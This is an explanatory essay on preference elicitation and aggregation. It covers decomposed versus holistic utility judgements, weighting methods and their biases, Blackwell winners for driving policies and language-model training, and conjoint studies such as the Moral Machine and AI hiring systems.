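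### Fischer's cars and jobs

In Fischer's first experiment, five students at the University of Michigan judged hypothetical compact cars. The descriptions gave three attributes for 12 of the cars (steering, fuel economy and rear-seat comfort) and nine for the other 18. The students judged each car as a whole in three ways: they rated it from 0 to 100, gave its difference in dollar value from a standard car, and said what chance of getting the best car, and otherwise the worst, would be as attractive as getting this one for certain. They then made the same three kinds of judgement about single attributes, and Fischer added up the results.

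The decomposed methods agreed with one another more closely than the direct methods did. With nine attributes, the median correlations between pairs of decomposed methods were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.92, against 0.95, 0.87 and 0.84 for the corresponding pairs of direct methods. Fischer concluded that decomposition reduces random error. But all three decomposed methods add up scores on the same nine attributes, which tends to make their totals similar even if the weights differ. When Fischer compared only the rank orders of the cars, the decomposed methods had no clear advantage.

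The students' weights from the gamble method should have summed to 1, but they usually didn't, so Fischer rescaled them. Under the test that Winterfeldt and Fischer described a year later, a sum other than 1 is a sign that attributes interact. The rescaling may therefore have hidden evidence against the additive formula, or it may only have corrected for errors on some very difficult questions.

In the second experiment, ten engineering and business students rated 27 job offers, which combined three salaries ($9,000, $11,000 and $14,000), three cities (Boston, Cleveland and Tulsa) and three types of work that each student described for himself. For the median student, the decomposed values differed from the direct ratings by an average of 7 points out of 100. The students also rated five of the offers twice, and their two ratings differed by 6 points on average. The decomposed values therefore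 predicted a student's rating almost as well as another rating by the same student did. When the students judged the offers through gambles, the values from Fischer's three formulas differed from the direct judgements by 9 to 11 points, and repeated judgements differed by 9. *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures* (Fischer, 1977) also reports very similar utilities from the two approaches for jobs with three attributes.

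The design made it easier for the two methods to agree. Fischer gave the students the list of attributes, so both methods used the same information. He acknowledges that outside the laboratory a person's direct rating may reflect something missing from the list, such as having family in Tulsa. The students also made all their direct judgements first and may have remembered some of them when they scored the attributes.

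In the job experiment, a sum of separate effects for salary, city and work accounted for 99.2% of the systematic variation in the ratings of the whole group, but individuals can depart from this pattern. Fischer (1976), in *Multidimensional utility models for risky and riskless choice*, analysed judgements of 27 job offers and found that additive models were excellent approximations for every subject. Yet half the subjects departed significantly from additivity, some substantially. Several also broke ordering conditions that both additive and multiplicative formulas require. Every subject broke some condition in a minor way, which Fischer thought might mostly be random error.

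An additive formula can correlate well with someone's preferences and still get an important preference wrong. For example, the user who resents purchases made without her permission has utilities of 100 for a finished and authorised booking, 20 for a finished but unauthorised one, 40 for an authorised failure and 30 for neither. The best-fitting sum gives these outcomes 82.5, 37.5, 57.5 and 12.5. These values have a correlation of 0.83 with her utilities, within the range that the early studies reported as good agreement. But the formula puts an unauthorised purchase 25 points above doing nothing, although she would rather the assistant did nothing.

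In simulations with 1,000 random options, Fischer found that an additive formula approximated some interactions much better than others. With nine attributes, it correlated at 0.99 with a formula that included the product of every pair of attributes, but at only 0.48 with one that included the product of all nine. The latter formula might suit an errand that is worth much only if everything goes right.

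### Asking for weights

The simplest way to get weights is to ask how important each attribute is. Fischer's students gave 100 to the most important attribute and rated the others as percentages of it. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) describes a variant in which people give the least important attribute a 1 and say how many times more important each of the others is. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the answers are unreliable on retest. The question "How important is price?" is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify the range of prices.

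In swing weighting, people judge how much it is worth to move each attribute across its whole range, from its worst level to its best. An interviewer might ask a user to imagine a train-booking assistant that takes 20 minutes, buys a £90 ticket and pays without asking. The user can improve one attribute to its best level, by cutting the time to two minutes, cutting the price to £30 or having the assistant ask for approval before it pays. If she picks the price, that improvement gets 100 points. She might then give 70 points to the improvement in approval and 30 to the improvement in speed. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50 for price, 0.35 for approval and 0.15 for speed.

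In a trade-off question, she instead adjusts one option until it is as good as another. If an assistant buys a £30 ticket without asking, how expensive a ticket could another assistant buy, after asking, and be just as good? If she says £72, then approval is worth £42 to her. That is 70% of the £60 price range, which agrees with her swing weights if every pound matters equally. However, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, cite a study in which users were less willing to accept a decision aid that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. They found it more effortful and thought it less accurate, though their decisions weren't necessarily worse.

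In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Saaty presents in *How To Make A Decision*, the user compares attributes in pairs, saying which matters more and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers form a matrix of ratios, and the attributes' weights come from the eigenvector for its largest eigenvalue, λ. Zhang and colleagues propose using AHP to set priorities for an AI system that approves loans. A policy maker would compare the system's profit and two measures of its fairness.

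Suppose the user says that price is three times as important as approval and approval is twice as important as speed. To be perfectly consistent, she must then say that price is six times as important as speed. If she says three times, her weights come out at about 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16, a compromise between her answers. The consistency index measures how far n attributes are from perfect consistency:

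consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1).

The consistency ratio divides this index by the average index of matrices filled in at random. Tummala and Wan study that average in *On the Sampling Distribution of the Random Consistency Index*. Analysts commonly take it to be 0.58 for three attributes, which gives the user a ratio of about 0.05, below the usual limit of 0.10. If she had said that price was only twice as important as speed, her ratio would have been about 0.12, and an analyst would normally ask her to reconsider.

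The ratio measures whether the user's comparisons multiply together properly, not whether they are true. If she misread the scale and entered every comparison in reverse, her ratio would be the same, even though speed would have the largest weight. With only two attributes the ratio can't detect anything, because there is no second comparison to contradict the first. It also doesn't show whether she had the right ranges in mind, whether an attribute is missing or whether she would give the same answers next week.

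Morera and Budescu (1998), in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*, compared AHP and a swing-weight method with direct judgements, and repeated the judgements after a delay. If splitting up a problem makes it easier, decomposed judgements should be more stable than direct ones, especially for complex decisions. AHP failed this prediction on a measure that used only the order of the answers. On a measure that used their numerical values, the trends for the swing-weight method went against the predicted effect of complexity. Complexity did not significantly affect how well the direct and decomposed judgements agreed.

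### Ranges and splits

When an attribute's range gets wider, its weight should increase, but people often leave it almost unchanged. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported this from experiments in 1993. Suppose saving a minute is worth £1 to a user, and the available assistants take 2 to 12 minutes to find tickets that cost £30 to £50. The range of times is worth £10 to her and the range of prices £20, so the weights should be 1/3 for time and 2/3 for price. If an assistant that takes 42 minutes is added, the range of times is worth £40, so the weights should become 2/3 for time and 1/3 for price.

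If she keeps the old weights, the formula values 40 minutes at £10 (half of the £20 price range), or 25p a minute. It will then reject an assistant that saves her 20 minutes for an extra £10, which she should accept at her real rate of £1 a minute.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, objects to "local" scales, which run from the worst to the best of the options. They can make a small difference look large, since a range of two to three minutes fills the whole scale just as a range of two to 42 minutes does. A global scale keeps the same endpoints whatever the options are, so adding an assistant to the comparison doesn't change what the weights mean. The user still has to consider those endpoints when she sets her weights.

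Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people also tend to give an attribute more total weight when an analyst splits it into parts. Suppose a user gives speed 100 points and permission 80, so permission has 44% of the weight. The fast assistant scores 9 for speed and 3 for permission, and the careful one scores 4 and 9. The fast assistant has the higher weighted average, 6.3 against 6.2.

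An analyst now splits permission into "asks before paying" and "asks before using stored details". The user gives these 60 and 50 points and leaves speed at 100, so permission now has 110 points out of 210, or 52%. If each assistant gets its old permission score on both parts, the careful assistant wins by 6.6 to 5.9, even though neither assistant has changed. A rubric that counts every item equally has the same problem if it contains six items about accuracy and two about caution. The analyst can avoid this problem by asking the user to weight permission as a whole and then divide that weight between the parts.

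### Why equal weights do so well

Neither mistake necessarily causes much disagreement with direct ratings. In the example with the wider range, the wrong weights undervalue a minute by a factor of four. But if the assistants' times and prices vary equally over their ranges and are unrelated, the totals from those weights still have a correlation of 0.80 with the correct totals.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had pointed out this insensitivity in 1974. They found that formulas with equal weights often predict an outcome, such as students' grades, nearly as well as formulas with weights fitted to the data. Equal weights can even do better on new cases, because fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the original sample. In Fischer's simulations with nine unrelated attributes, scores from equal weights correlated at 0.89 with scores from weights running from 9 down to 1. The correlation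 fell to 0.77 when the weights ran from 81 down to 1, so large errors in the weights can still affect the results.

Equal weights do well only if each attribute is scored so that more is better, and options that are good on one attribute are not systematically bad on another. Suppose a user gives speed three times the weight of permission, and the two sets of scores vary equally. The table compares her totals with equal-weight totals.

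| Correlation between speed and permission scores | Correlation between the two sets of totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

If she dislikes being asked for permission, and her weights are 3 and −1, the figure for unrelated scores falls from 0.89 to 0.45. Negative correlations are common in real decisions because people drop options that are bad in every respect. A user who has ruled out assistants that are both slow and careless must choose between fast ones that don't ask and slow ones that do, and the weights then matter a great deal.

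Fischer's job offers were a much less demanding test. They included every combination of salary, city and type of work, so the attributes were uncorrelated. In 189 of the 351 pairs, or 54%, one job was at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, so any positive weights would rank those pairs correctly. Type of work accounted for 66.5% of the systematic variation in the ratings, city for 19.6% and salary for 13.1%. But an otherwise correct formula that gave all three attributes equal influence would have correlated at about 0.94 with the average ratings. Correlations in the mid 0.90s, like those Fischer obtained for his students, are therefore weak evidence that the weights were right.

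Weights often differ even when the overall values are similar. Fischer describes a 1971 study by von Winterfeldt in which different ways of asking for weights produced quite different weights but very similar overall values. In O'Connor's work on water quality, experts' weights correlated only moderately, but their overall indices were close. This similarity helps someone who wants to rank a varied set of options. It is less helpful to a developer who needs to know how many extra minutes people would accept for a request for approval, because that depends on the ratio of two weights. A better test would ask subjects to choose between options that different weights rank differently.

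### Which judgement is the standard?

Fischer treats high correlations with direct ratings as support for decomposition. He suggests that the direct ratings were noisy in the study with correlations in the low 0.60s. He may be right, but if low agreement only discredits the direct ratings, no result can count against decomposition. His explanation needs separate evidence, such as a retest showing that people couldn't reproduce their ratings.

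The argument against treating direct ratings as the truth is that decomposition was meant to correct them. If people's overall ratings were accurate enough to be the standard, there would be no need to ask about attributes. A formula that reproduced those ratings perfectly would also reproduce any tendency to neglect attributes, so on this view some disagreement between the formula and the ratings is a good sign.

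The case for direct ratings is that people may know which option they want better than they know the inputs to the formula. Few users have considered how many minutes a confirmation is worth, and that question may be harder than choosing an assistant. A direct rating can also reflect interactions between attributes, and attributes that nobody listed.

Some decision analysts avoided the comparison. They argued that if a person accepts the axioms, and her answers pass the tests for a formula, the formula gives the right result whatever her direct rating is. The argument holds only if her answers are accurate. A user who ignores the change in range would get a logically valid calculation with the wrong weights.

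An outside standard would settle whether decomposed or direct judgements are better. Some tasks have one, but a user's preference between two train-booking assistants does not. Fischer knew of two studies that used such a standard, and in both, decomposed judgements were slightly better. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) divided 151 people into two groups and gave one group a problem in parts and the other the same problem whole. The group that got the parts made better judgements, especially on problems that people knew little about. But *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), a doctoral thesis that compared the two kinds of judgement on agreement, stability and accuracy, found that the case for decomposition depended on which of these was the criterion.

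People may not have a settled preference for the two methods to measure. Pommeranz and colleagues review evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the type of question affects the result. In one set of studies, people gave more weight to the most important attribute when they chose between options than when they adjusted one option to match another. A trade-off question and a choice can therefore imply different weights even if the person answers both carefully.

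When the two methods disagree, an analyst can show the user both results and ask what she wants to change. She might add a missing attribute, lower a weight once she sees that it makes a confirmation worth £42, or decide that her overall rating was careless. Her revised answer is easier to defend than either original because she gave it after seeing both. But she may have deferred to the analyst and the formula, and the analyst can't rule that out by checking that the two methods now agree.

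## Driving policies compared on several criteria

Fischer compared each student's attribute scores with their overall ratings. Bhatia and colleagues instead pooled a crowd's answers to find out whether people's verdicts on separate criteria could lead to a driving policy that the crowd prefers to the winner of an overall vote. Their method can recommend a mixture of policies, and the mixture depends on minimum standards that somebody has to set.

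### The policies and the first survey

The researchers programmed five policies for a simulated car:

- A keeps to the right-hand lane and drives slowly.
- B keeps to the left-hand lane and drives as fast as possible.
- C drives conservatively and avoids collisions.
- D steers towards other cars and obstacles.
- E keeps to the centre lane and gets ahead of other cars when it can.

Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared all ten pairs. For each pair they watched bird's-eye animations of both policies on an empty road, a road with cones and a road with other cars. They then picked the policy that was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. A sixth question asked which policy they would choose to take them to their destination. (The published percentages include 11% and 45%, which 50 answers cannot produce.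 They all fit 44 answers, so the analysis probably left a few people out.)

C won the overall vote against each of the others. The table gives the percentage who picked C.

| C against | Less aggressive | More predictable | Quicker | More conservative | Lower collision risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 50 | 75 | 55 | 59 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 11 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| D | 55 | 43 | 73 | 48 | 55 | 57 |
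| E | 57 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 57 | 61 |

The subjects also rated the importance of each criterion, and their average weights were almost equal, from 0.18 to 0.22. Bhatia and colleagues tried these weights and eight other sets, some fitted to the survey answers and some fixed in advance, and policy C came first with all nine. With equal weights, C gets 57% against B, because it gets only 11% on quickness but about 70% on each of the other four criteria.

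The criteria overlap, as a NeurIPS reviewer of Bhatia and colleagues' paper objected. "Less aggressive", "more conservative" and "lower collision risk" all describe caution, and the subjects gave them 61% of the total weight on average, so a weighted sum may count caution more than once. The scoring also assumes that everyone wants a more conservative car, though a passenger in a hurry might not. The subjects split evenly on whether D, which steers towards obstacles, was more likely to collide than A or E, perhaps because the animations made collision risk hard to judge.

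### The von Neumann winner

An option that beats every other option in a majority vote is a Condorcet winner. Sometimes there isn't one, so Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed the von Neumann winner, a mixture of options that has at least a 50% chance of beating any single option. If the mixture picks option a with probability w(a), and P(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, the condition is

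Σ w(a) · P(a, b) ≥ ½ for every option b.

In rock-paper-scissors, the von Neumann winner plays each move a third of the time. A von Neumann winner always exists. If two players each choose a mixture and try to win the vote, whoever chooses second can tie by copying the first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that choosing first is no disadvantage in this game, so some mixture guarantees the first player at least a tie. A Condorcet winner is also the von Neumann winner, so C was the von Neumann winner of the overall vote.

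The formula assumes linearity, meaning that a mixture's share of the vote is the average of the shares its parts would get. Bhatia and colleagues' half-and-half mixture of a comfortable policy and a fast one breaks this assumption. Against the comfortable policy, the comfortable policy itself would get 50% and the fast policy gets 40%, so the mixture should get 45%, but it wins a majority. Linearity does hold in this example for the votes on comfort alone and on speed alone. Bhatia and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrative, and the real survey data are less tidy.

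### Minimum standards instead of weights

With several criteria, each comparison produces a vector of percentages, one for each criterion. A target set S contains all the vectors that someone has declared acceptable, such as those with at least 40% on every criterion. The Blackwell winner is the mixture π that minimises

the maximum, over all rivals π′, of the distance from P(π, π′) to S,

where P(π, π′) is the vector that π gets against π′. The study measured distance in a way that, for a simple list of minimums, equals the largest shortfall on any criterion.

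Suppose 90% of people find a smooth policy more comfortable than a fast one, and 10% find it quicker. The preference matrices, which give the percentage who pick the row's policy over the column's, are:

| | Comfort: smooth | Comfort: fast | Speed: smooth | Speed: fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Fast | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

A mixture does worst on comfort against the smooth policy and worst on speed against the fast one. With a target of at least 40% on both criteria, the results are:

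| Smooth policy's share of the mixture | Comfort against smooth | Speed against fast | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 30 points |
| 75% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 10 points |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 30 points |

The Blackwell winner is the half-and-half mixture, although it misses the target by 10 points. Someone who knew the rival in advance could copy it and get 50% on both criteria, but a person who has to choose first cannot guarantee even 40% on both. The minimax theorem therefore doesn't extend to vector payoffs, as David Blackwell showed in 1956, so Bhatia and colleagues look for the mixture that comes closest to the target.

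No set of weights makes this mixture the only winner. The smooth policy wins if comfort has more than half the weight, and the fast policy wins if speed does. If the weights are equal, all mixtures tie. Bhatia and colleagues prove that for any weights, some target set gives the same winner, but that some target sets have winners that no weights can pick out.

The Blackwell winner depends on the target as well as the votes. If the minimum for speed drops from 40% to 20% and the votes stay the same, the winner becomes a mixture that is 75% smooth, which meets the new target exactly.

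### How the mixtures fared with people

For the driving study, the researchers chose two target sets before collecting data. The first required at least 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on each of the other criteria. The second required at least 25% on every criterion, with aggressiveness and collision risk adding up to at least 90%. Policy C fails both because it gets only 11% on quickness against policy B.

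The Blackwell winner for the first set, R1, is 31% E, 30% C, 15% B, 15% D and 9% A. The winner for the second set, R2, is 65% E, 31% C and 4% the other three combined. E helps R2 on quickness, because 32% of people found E quicker than B. Based on the first survey, R2 is expected to get 25% on quickness against B, and its percentages for aggressiveness and collision risk against C are expected to add up to 90, so it only just meets the second target.

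A second survey of 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the five original policies. R2 beat C by 66% to 34%, but R1 lost to C by 71% to 29%. If people had chosen between R2 and C at random, R2 would have done this well about 3% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the multi-criteria method beat both the overall vote and the weighted sums. However, they would have counted a win by either mixture as a success, and the chance that at least one of the two would do this well by luck is up to 6%.

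Another weakness of the comparison with C is that the second group of subjects never compared C with E directly. R2 is mostly E, and it beat E by only 51% to 49%. The second group may have liked E more than the first group did, and then the mixing would explain less of R2's win over C. The researchers tried to keep the groups similar by recruiting only in the United States, at the same time and on the same day of the week, but they couldn't ensure that the same people took part.

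The second survey also tests linearity. The predictions below are averages of the first survey's percentages, weighted by each policy's share of the mixture.

| Against C | R1 predicted | R1 observed | R2 predicted | R2 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 44 | 22 | 45 | 66 |
| More predictable | 45 | 32 | 44 | 61 |
| Quicker | 47 | 76 | 43 | 44 |
| More conservative | 44 | 20 | 44 | 71 |
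| Lower collision risk | 44 | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| Overall | 40 | 29 | 42 | 66 |

Linearity fails overall, as in the illustrative example, and also on most of the single criteria. With 41 people, chance could explain the smaller gaps, but probably not those of more than 20 points. R1 even missed its target against C on aggressiveness, conservativeness and collision risk.

The way the simulator mixed policies may explain this. It drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so the car could change its driving style four times on the longer, 80-step roads. Subjects had no reason to rate the whole journey as the average of the policies in it, since a short burst of reckless driving could make all of it look aggressive. If so, R2's success is evidence that people liked one particular way of driving, but weak evidence for the theory that produced it.

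### Who decides what is acceptable

The researchers chose both target sets themselves, and the policy from one set won while the policy from the other lost. Several of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that the paper gave no guidance on choosing a target, and one asked whether people could be asked to supply it. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves the choice to the designer and that a bad choice could lead to unexpected behaviour in the real world.

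People might find these targets hard to set, because the percentages count votes and don't measure the size of the differences between policies. If everyone notices that B is quicker than C, C gets 0% on quickness, whether the difference is ten seconds or ten minutes. A minimum of 25% therefore doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable. A passenger could say how many extra minutes she would accept for a safer journey, but the target set doesn't record that.

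### Consistent people with cyclic majorities

A majority vote can be inconsistent even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three passengers rank three policies:

- Ana: smooth, fast, cautious
- Ben: fast, cautious, smooth
- Cara: cautious, smooth, fast

Ana and Cara prefer smooth to fast, Ana and Ben prefer fast to cautious, and Ben and Cara prefer cautious to smooth. Each policy loses to another by two votes to one, although no passenger's own preferences form a cycle. The von Neumann winner chooses each policy with probability one third and ties with all three.

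Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the same pattern with three equal groups of people. They prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can score the winner of each majority vote above the loser if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the three passengers' votes would give all three policies the same score, so it would predict that the winner of each pair gets 50% of the votes, when it actually gets 67%.

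Cycles are not especially rare in theory. Liu and colleagues simulated ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three options, and about 6% of them produced a cycle. They also proved that, with at least three people, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of options grows. The proof assumes that people's rankings are drawn independently at random and that no option is overwhelmingly better than the rest. Raters who agree about which answers are bad will produce fewer cycles.

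The first driving survey also contains a cycle, in the comparisons on collision risk. Policy A beat B with 52% of the votes, B beat E with 55% and E beat A with 57%. If 44 people answered, the winners got 23, 24 and 25 votes, so one changed answer would have produced a tie between A and B. The cycle doesn't affect which policy looks safest, because C beat all three.

### From the group back to the individual

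Checking whether majority preferences form a cycle therefore doesn't establish whether each person's preferences are consistent. For example, if Ana and Ben both rank smooth driving above fast and fast above cautious, the majority does too, even if Cara's preferences form a cycle.

Weights fitted to a group can mislead in a similar way. Suppose everyone agrees that one policy is more comfortable and the other is quicker. Six of ten passengers care only about comfort, and the other four only about speed. The comfortable policy gets 60% of the vote, and weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for speed reproduce that figure exactly, but none of the passengers makes the trade-off those weights describe. Group votes also do not show whether comfort and speed interact in any one person's preferences.

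A passenger who valued a mixture of two policies at the average of their values would never prefer the mixture to both. In the second survey, 27 of the 41 subjects chose R2, which is mainly a mixture of C and E, over C, and 21 chose it over E, so at least seven chose it over both. They may have liked the changing style, but someone who answered at random would also choose R2 both times in a quarter of cases. Repeating the questions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

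Each subject in the first survey compared every pair of policies, on every criterion and overall. These data are enough to check each person's answers for cycles and to test whether their judgements on the criteria predict their overall choices. Bhatia and colleagues analysed only the pooled percentages, which show which policies won more votes but not whether any individual's judgements on the separate criteria agreed with their overall one.

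### An extension to language models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, adapted the Blackwell winner for training language models. Their judge is another language model, which compares two answers to a request on each item of a checklist written for that request. The training method, PROSPER, looks for the model π with the highest value of

the minimum, over checklist items k and rivals π′, of Pₖ(π, π′) + β · KL(π′, reference model).

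The first term is the chance that π beats the rival on item k. The second is a penalty that grows as the rival moves away from a fixed reference model, which keeps the rival from becoming impossibly strong. Every item has the same minimum, so nobody has to choose a separate one for each criterion. Whoever writes the checklist makes the important decisions instead, and here the writer was also a language model.

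Zhang and colleagues tested a single judge on 100 requests and found frequent cycles when there were enough answers to compare. Disagreement between people cannot explain these cycles, because there was only one judge. Judging each checklist item separately reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them, so combining several criteria into one verdict caused only some of them.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROSPER scored 49.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general chat. A version trained on a single overall verdict scored 44.2, and one trained on a weighted sum of the items scored 42.5. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, the three scored 55.4, 55.3 and 41.4, respectively. Separate verdicts clearly beat a single verdict only on Arena-Hard. A language model judged both benchmarks, so the scores don't measure whether people would prefer PROSPER's answers.

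## Choice experiments on crash dilemmas and AI hiring systems

The driving policies in Bhatia and colleagues' surveys differed in many ways at once, so the votes don't show which differences mattered to people. A choice experiment separates the effects of the attributes by setting each one at random. Political scientists usually call this a conjoint experiment, and they often analyse it without assuming preferences follow any particular formula.

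### From random profiles to an average effect

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* describes the usual procedure, which has five steps:

1. The researcher lists the attributes and the possible levels of each.
2. A computer draws a level for every attribute at random, and does this twice to make two profiles.
3. The respondent has to choose one profile. The chosen profile scores 1 and the other scores 0.
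4. The respondent repeats the task with new profiles, typically five to eight times.
5. The researcher compares how often people chose profiles with a given level and profiles without it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used this method to study AI systems that screen job applications. Some of their hypothetical systems let rejected applicants appeal to a human. People chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without one. The computer added appeals at random, so the two sets of systems were otherwise alike on average, and the appeal raised the chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points.

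This difference is an estimate of the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). For a change from level a₀ to level a₁, it is

AMCE = Σ p(z) · [P(chosen | a₁, z) − P(chosen | a₀, z)],

where z stands for everything else in the task (the profile's other attributes and all the attributes of its rival) and p(z) is the probability of that combination.

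The estimate depends on assumptions that *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) lists as stability, no carry-over and no profile-order effects. Together they mean that a respondent would make the same choice between two profiles regardless of what she saw in earlier tasks or which profile was on the left. Someone who pays more attention to errors after seeing a very inaccurate system would violate the no-carry-over assumption.

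Wang and colleagues checked for fatigue by adding the position of each task to their analysis, and no effect moved by as much as 0.1 points. But this check could hardly have detected fatigue, because respondents choose exactly one of the two systems in every task, so the average score is 0.5 however tired they are. Comparing the effects in the first task with those in the eighth would be a better test.

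### What the average leaves out

The AMCE also depends on p(z), the distribution the researcher chose for the other attributes. Suppose the user who resents purchases made without her permission chooses between random pairs of bookings. She always picks the one with the higher utility, and tosses a coin if they are identical. The table shows how often she would choose each type of booking.

| Booking | Utility | Chosen if half of bookings are authorised | Chosen if 80% are authorised |
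|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, authorised | 100 | 87.5% | 80% |
| Not finished, authorised | 40 | 62.5% | 40% |
| Not finished, not authorised | 30 | 37.5% | 15% |
| Finished, not authorised | 20 | 12.5% | 5% |

If half of the bookings are authorised, she chooses half of the finished bookings and half of the unfinished ones, so the AMCE of finishing is zero, although she always cares whether the assistant finishes. If 80% are authorised, her preferences are the same, but she chooses 65% of the finished bookings and 35% of the unfinished ones, so the AMCE is 30 points.

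No additive formula fits this user, but the AMCE is well defined for anyone, including her, so it can't show that preferences are additive. To look for an interaction, the researcher has to estimate the effect of finishing separately for authorised and unauthorised bookings.

Wang and colleagues point out that an AMCE can also have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. Suppose an experiment varies only the ticket price (£30 or £60) and whether the assistant asks before paying, with each level equally likely. Six of ten users care most about price and, at equal prices, would rather not be asked. The other four care most about being asked. Asking lowers the chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points among the six and raises it by 50 among the four. The AMCE is 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 50 = +5 points, so asking appears popular even though most users dislike it.

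### The Moral Machine

The best-known choice experiment about AI is the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car that couldn't avoid killing someone, and visitors decided whether it should stay on course or swerve. The dilemmas came in sessions of 13 and varied nine attributes:

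- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- people crossing legally or illegally
- higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

The strongest preferences were for saving humans, saving more lives and saving the young. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, or roughly 75% against 25% when a dilemma made visitors choose between them. Preferences for women, pedestrians and staying on course were weak. The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

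Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should treat different groups, one attribute at a time. A random half had to favour one group, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so.

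If the two halves were alike, at least 86% of people would save women when they have to choose but prefer equal treatment when it is available. These answers are consistent, because someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third would give both. Her forced choice correctly shows that she prefers saving women to saving men, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that she wants a car to consider sex at all.

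In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's survey mentioned killing, while the equal treatment option didn't. Bigman and Gray had also tried a version of the equal treatment option in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Equal treatment was still by far the most common choice for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

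The other argument used unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. The answers of 585,531 visitors confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness, swerving and whether the victims were passengers. It was also the most common answer for social status, although the same visitors' decisions had favoured people of higher status.

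The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's own decisions, which may have discouraged people from moving them far. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the sliders people had moved, but a slider's starting point may still influence someone who moves it slightly.

Both sides therefore agree that forced choices misrepresent people's preferences about social status. They still disagree about age, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment, while most slider users favoured the young. The samples, the wording and the starting positions all differed, so we can't tell from the data which of these explains the disagreement.

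### Job seekers choosing between hiring systems

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, and each made eight choices between two hiring systems that varied in six attributes. The table shows how many percentage points each change in an attribute added to the chance that people chose a system.

| Attribute | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | From AI alone to a human who sees the AI's suggestions | +28.7 |
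| Who decides | From AI alone to a human, after the AI has screened applicants | +25.7 |
| Error rate | From wrongly rejecting 30% of qualified applicants to 10% | +28.5 |
| Appeal | Adding human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | Adding the option of human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Explanation | Adding a meaningful explanation of the decision | +12.8 |
| Bias audit | Adding an independent audit | +6.8 |

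Giving a human the decision had about the same effect as cutting the error rate from 30% to 10%. Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean applicants would trade one for the other. A group average can describe a trade-off that no individual would make, as with the weights that fitted the passengers' vote on comfort and speed.

The study's main purpose was to find out why applicants value an appeal. If they value it only because it corrects mistakes, it should be worth more when the system makes more mistakes. Suppose applicants expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal would then remove 5 percentage points of error from a system with a 10% error rate and 15 from one with a 30% rate. Each point of error lowered a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points, so an appeal should raise that chance by about 7 points for the more accurate system and 21 for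 the other.

The effect of an appeal rose by only 0.1 points as the error rate went from 10% to 30%, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to treat any change of less than 5 points as negligible. The changes in the effects of the opt-out, the explanation and the bias audit also met this standard. This is stronger evidence that the changes are negligible than a non-significant interaction, which could result from a small sample.

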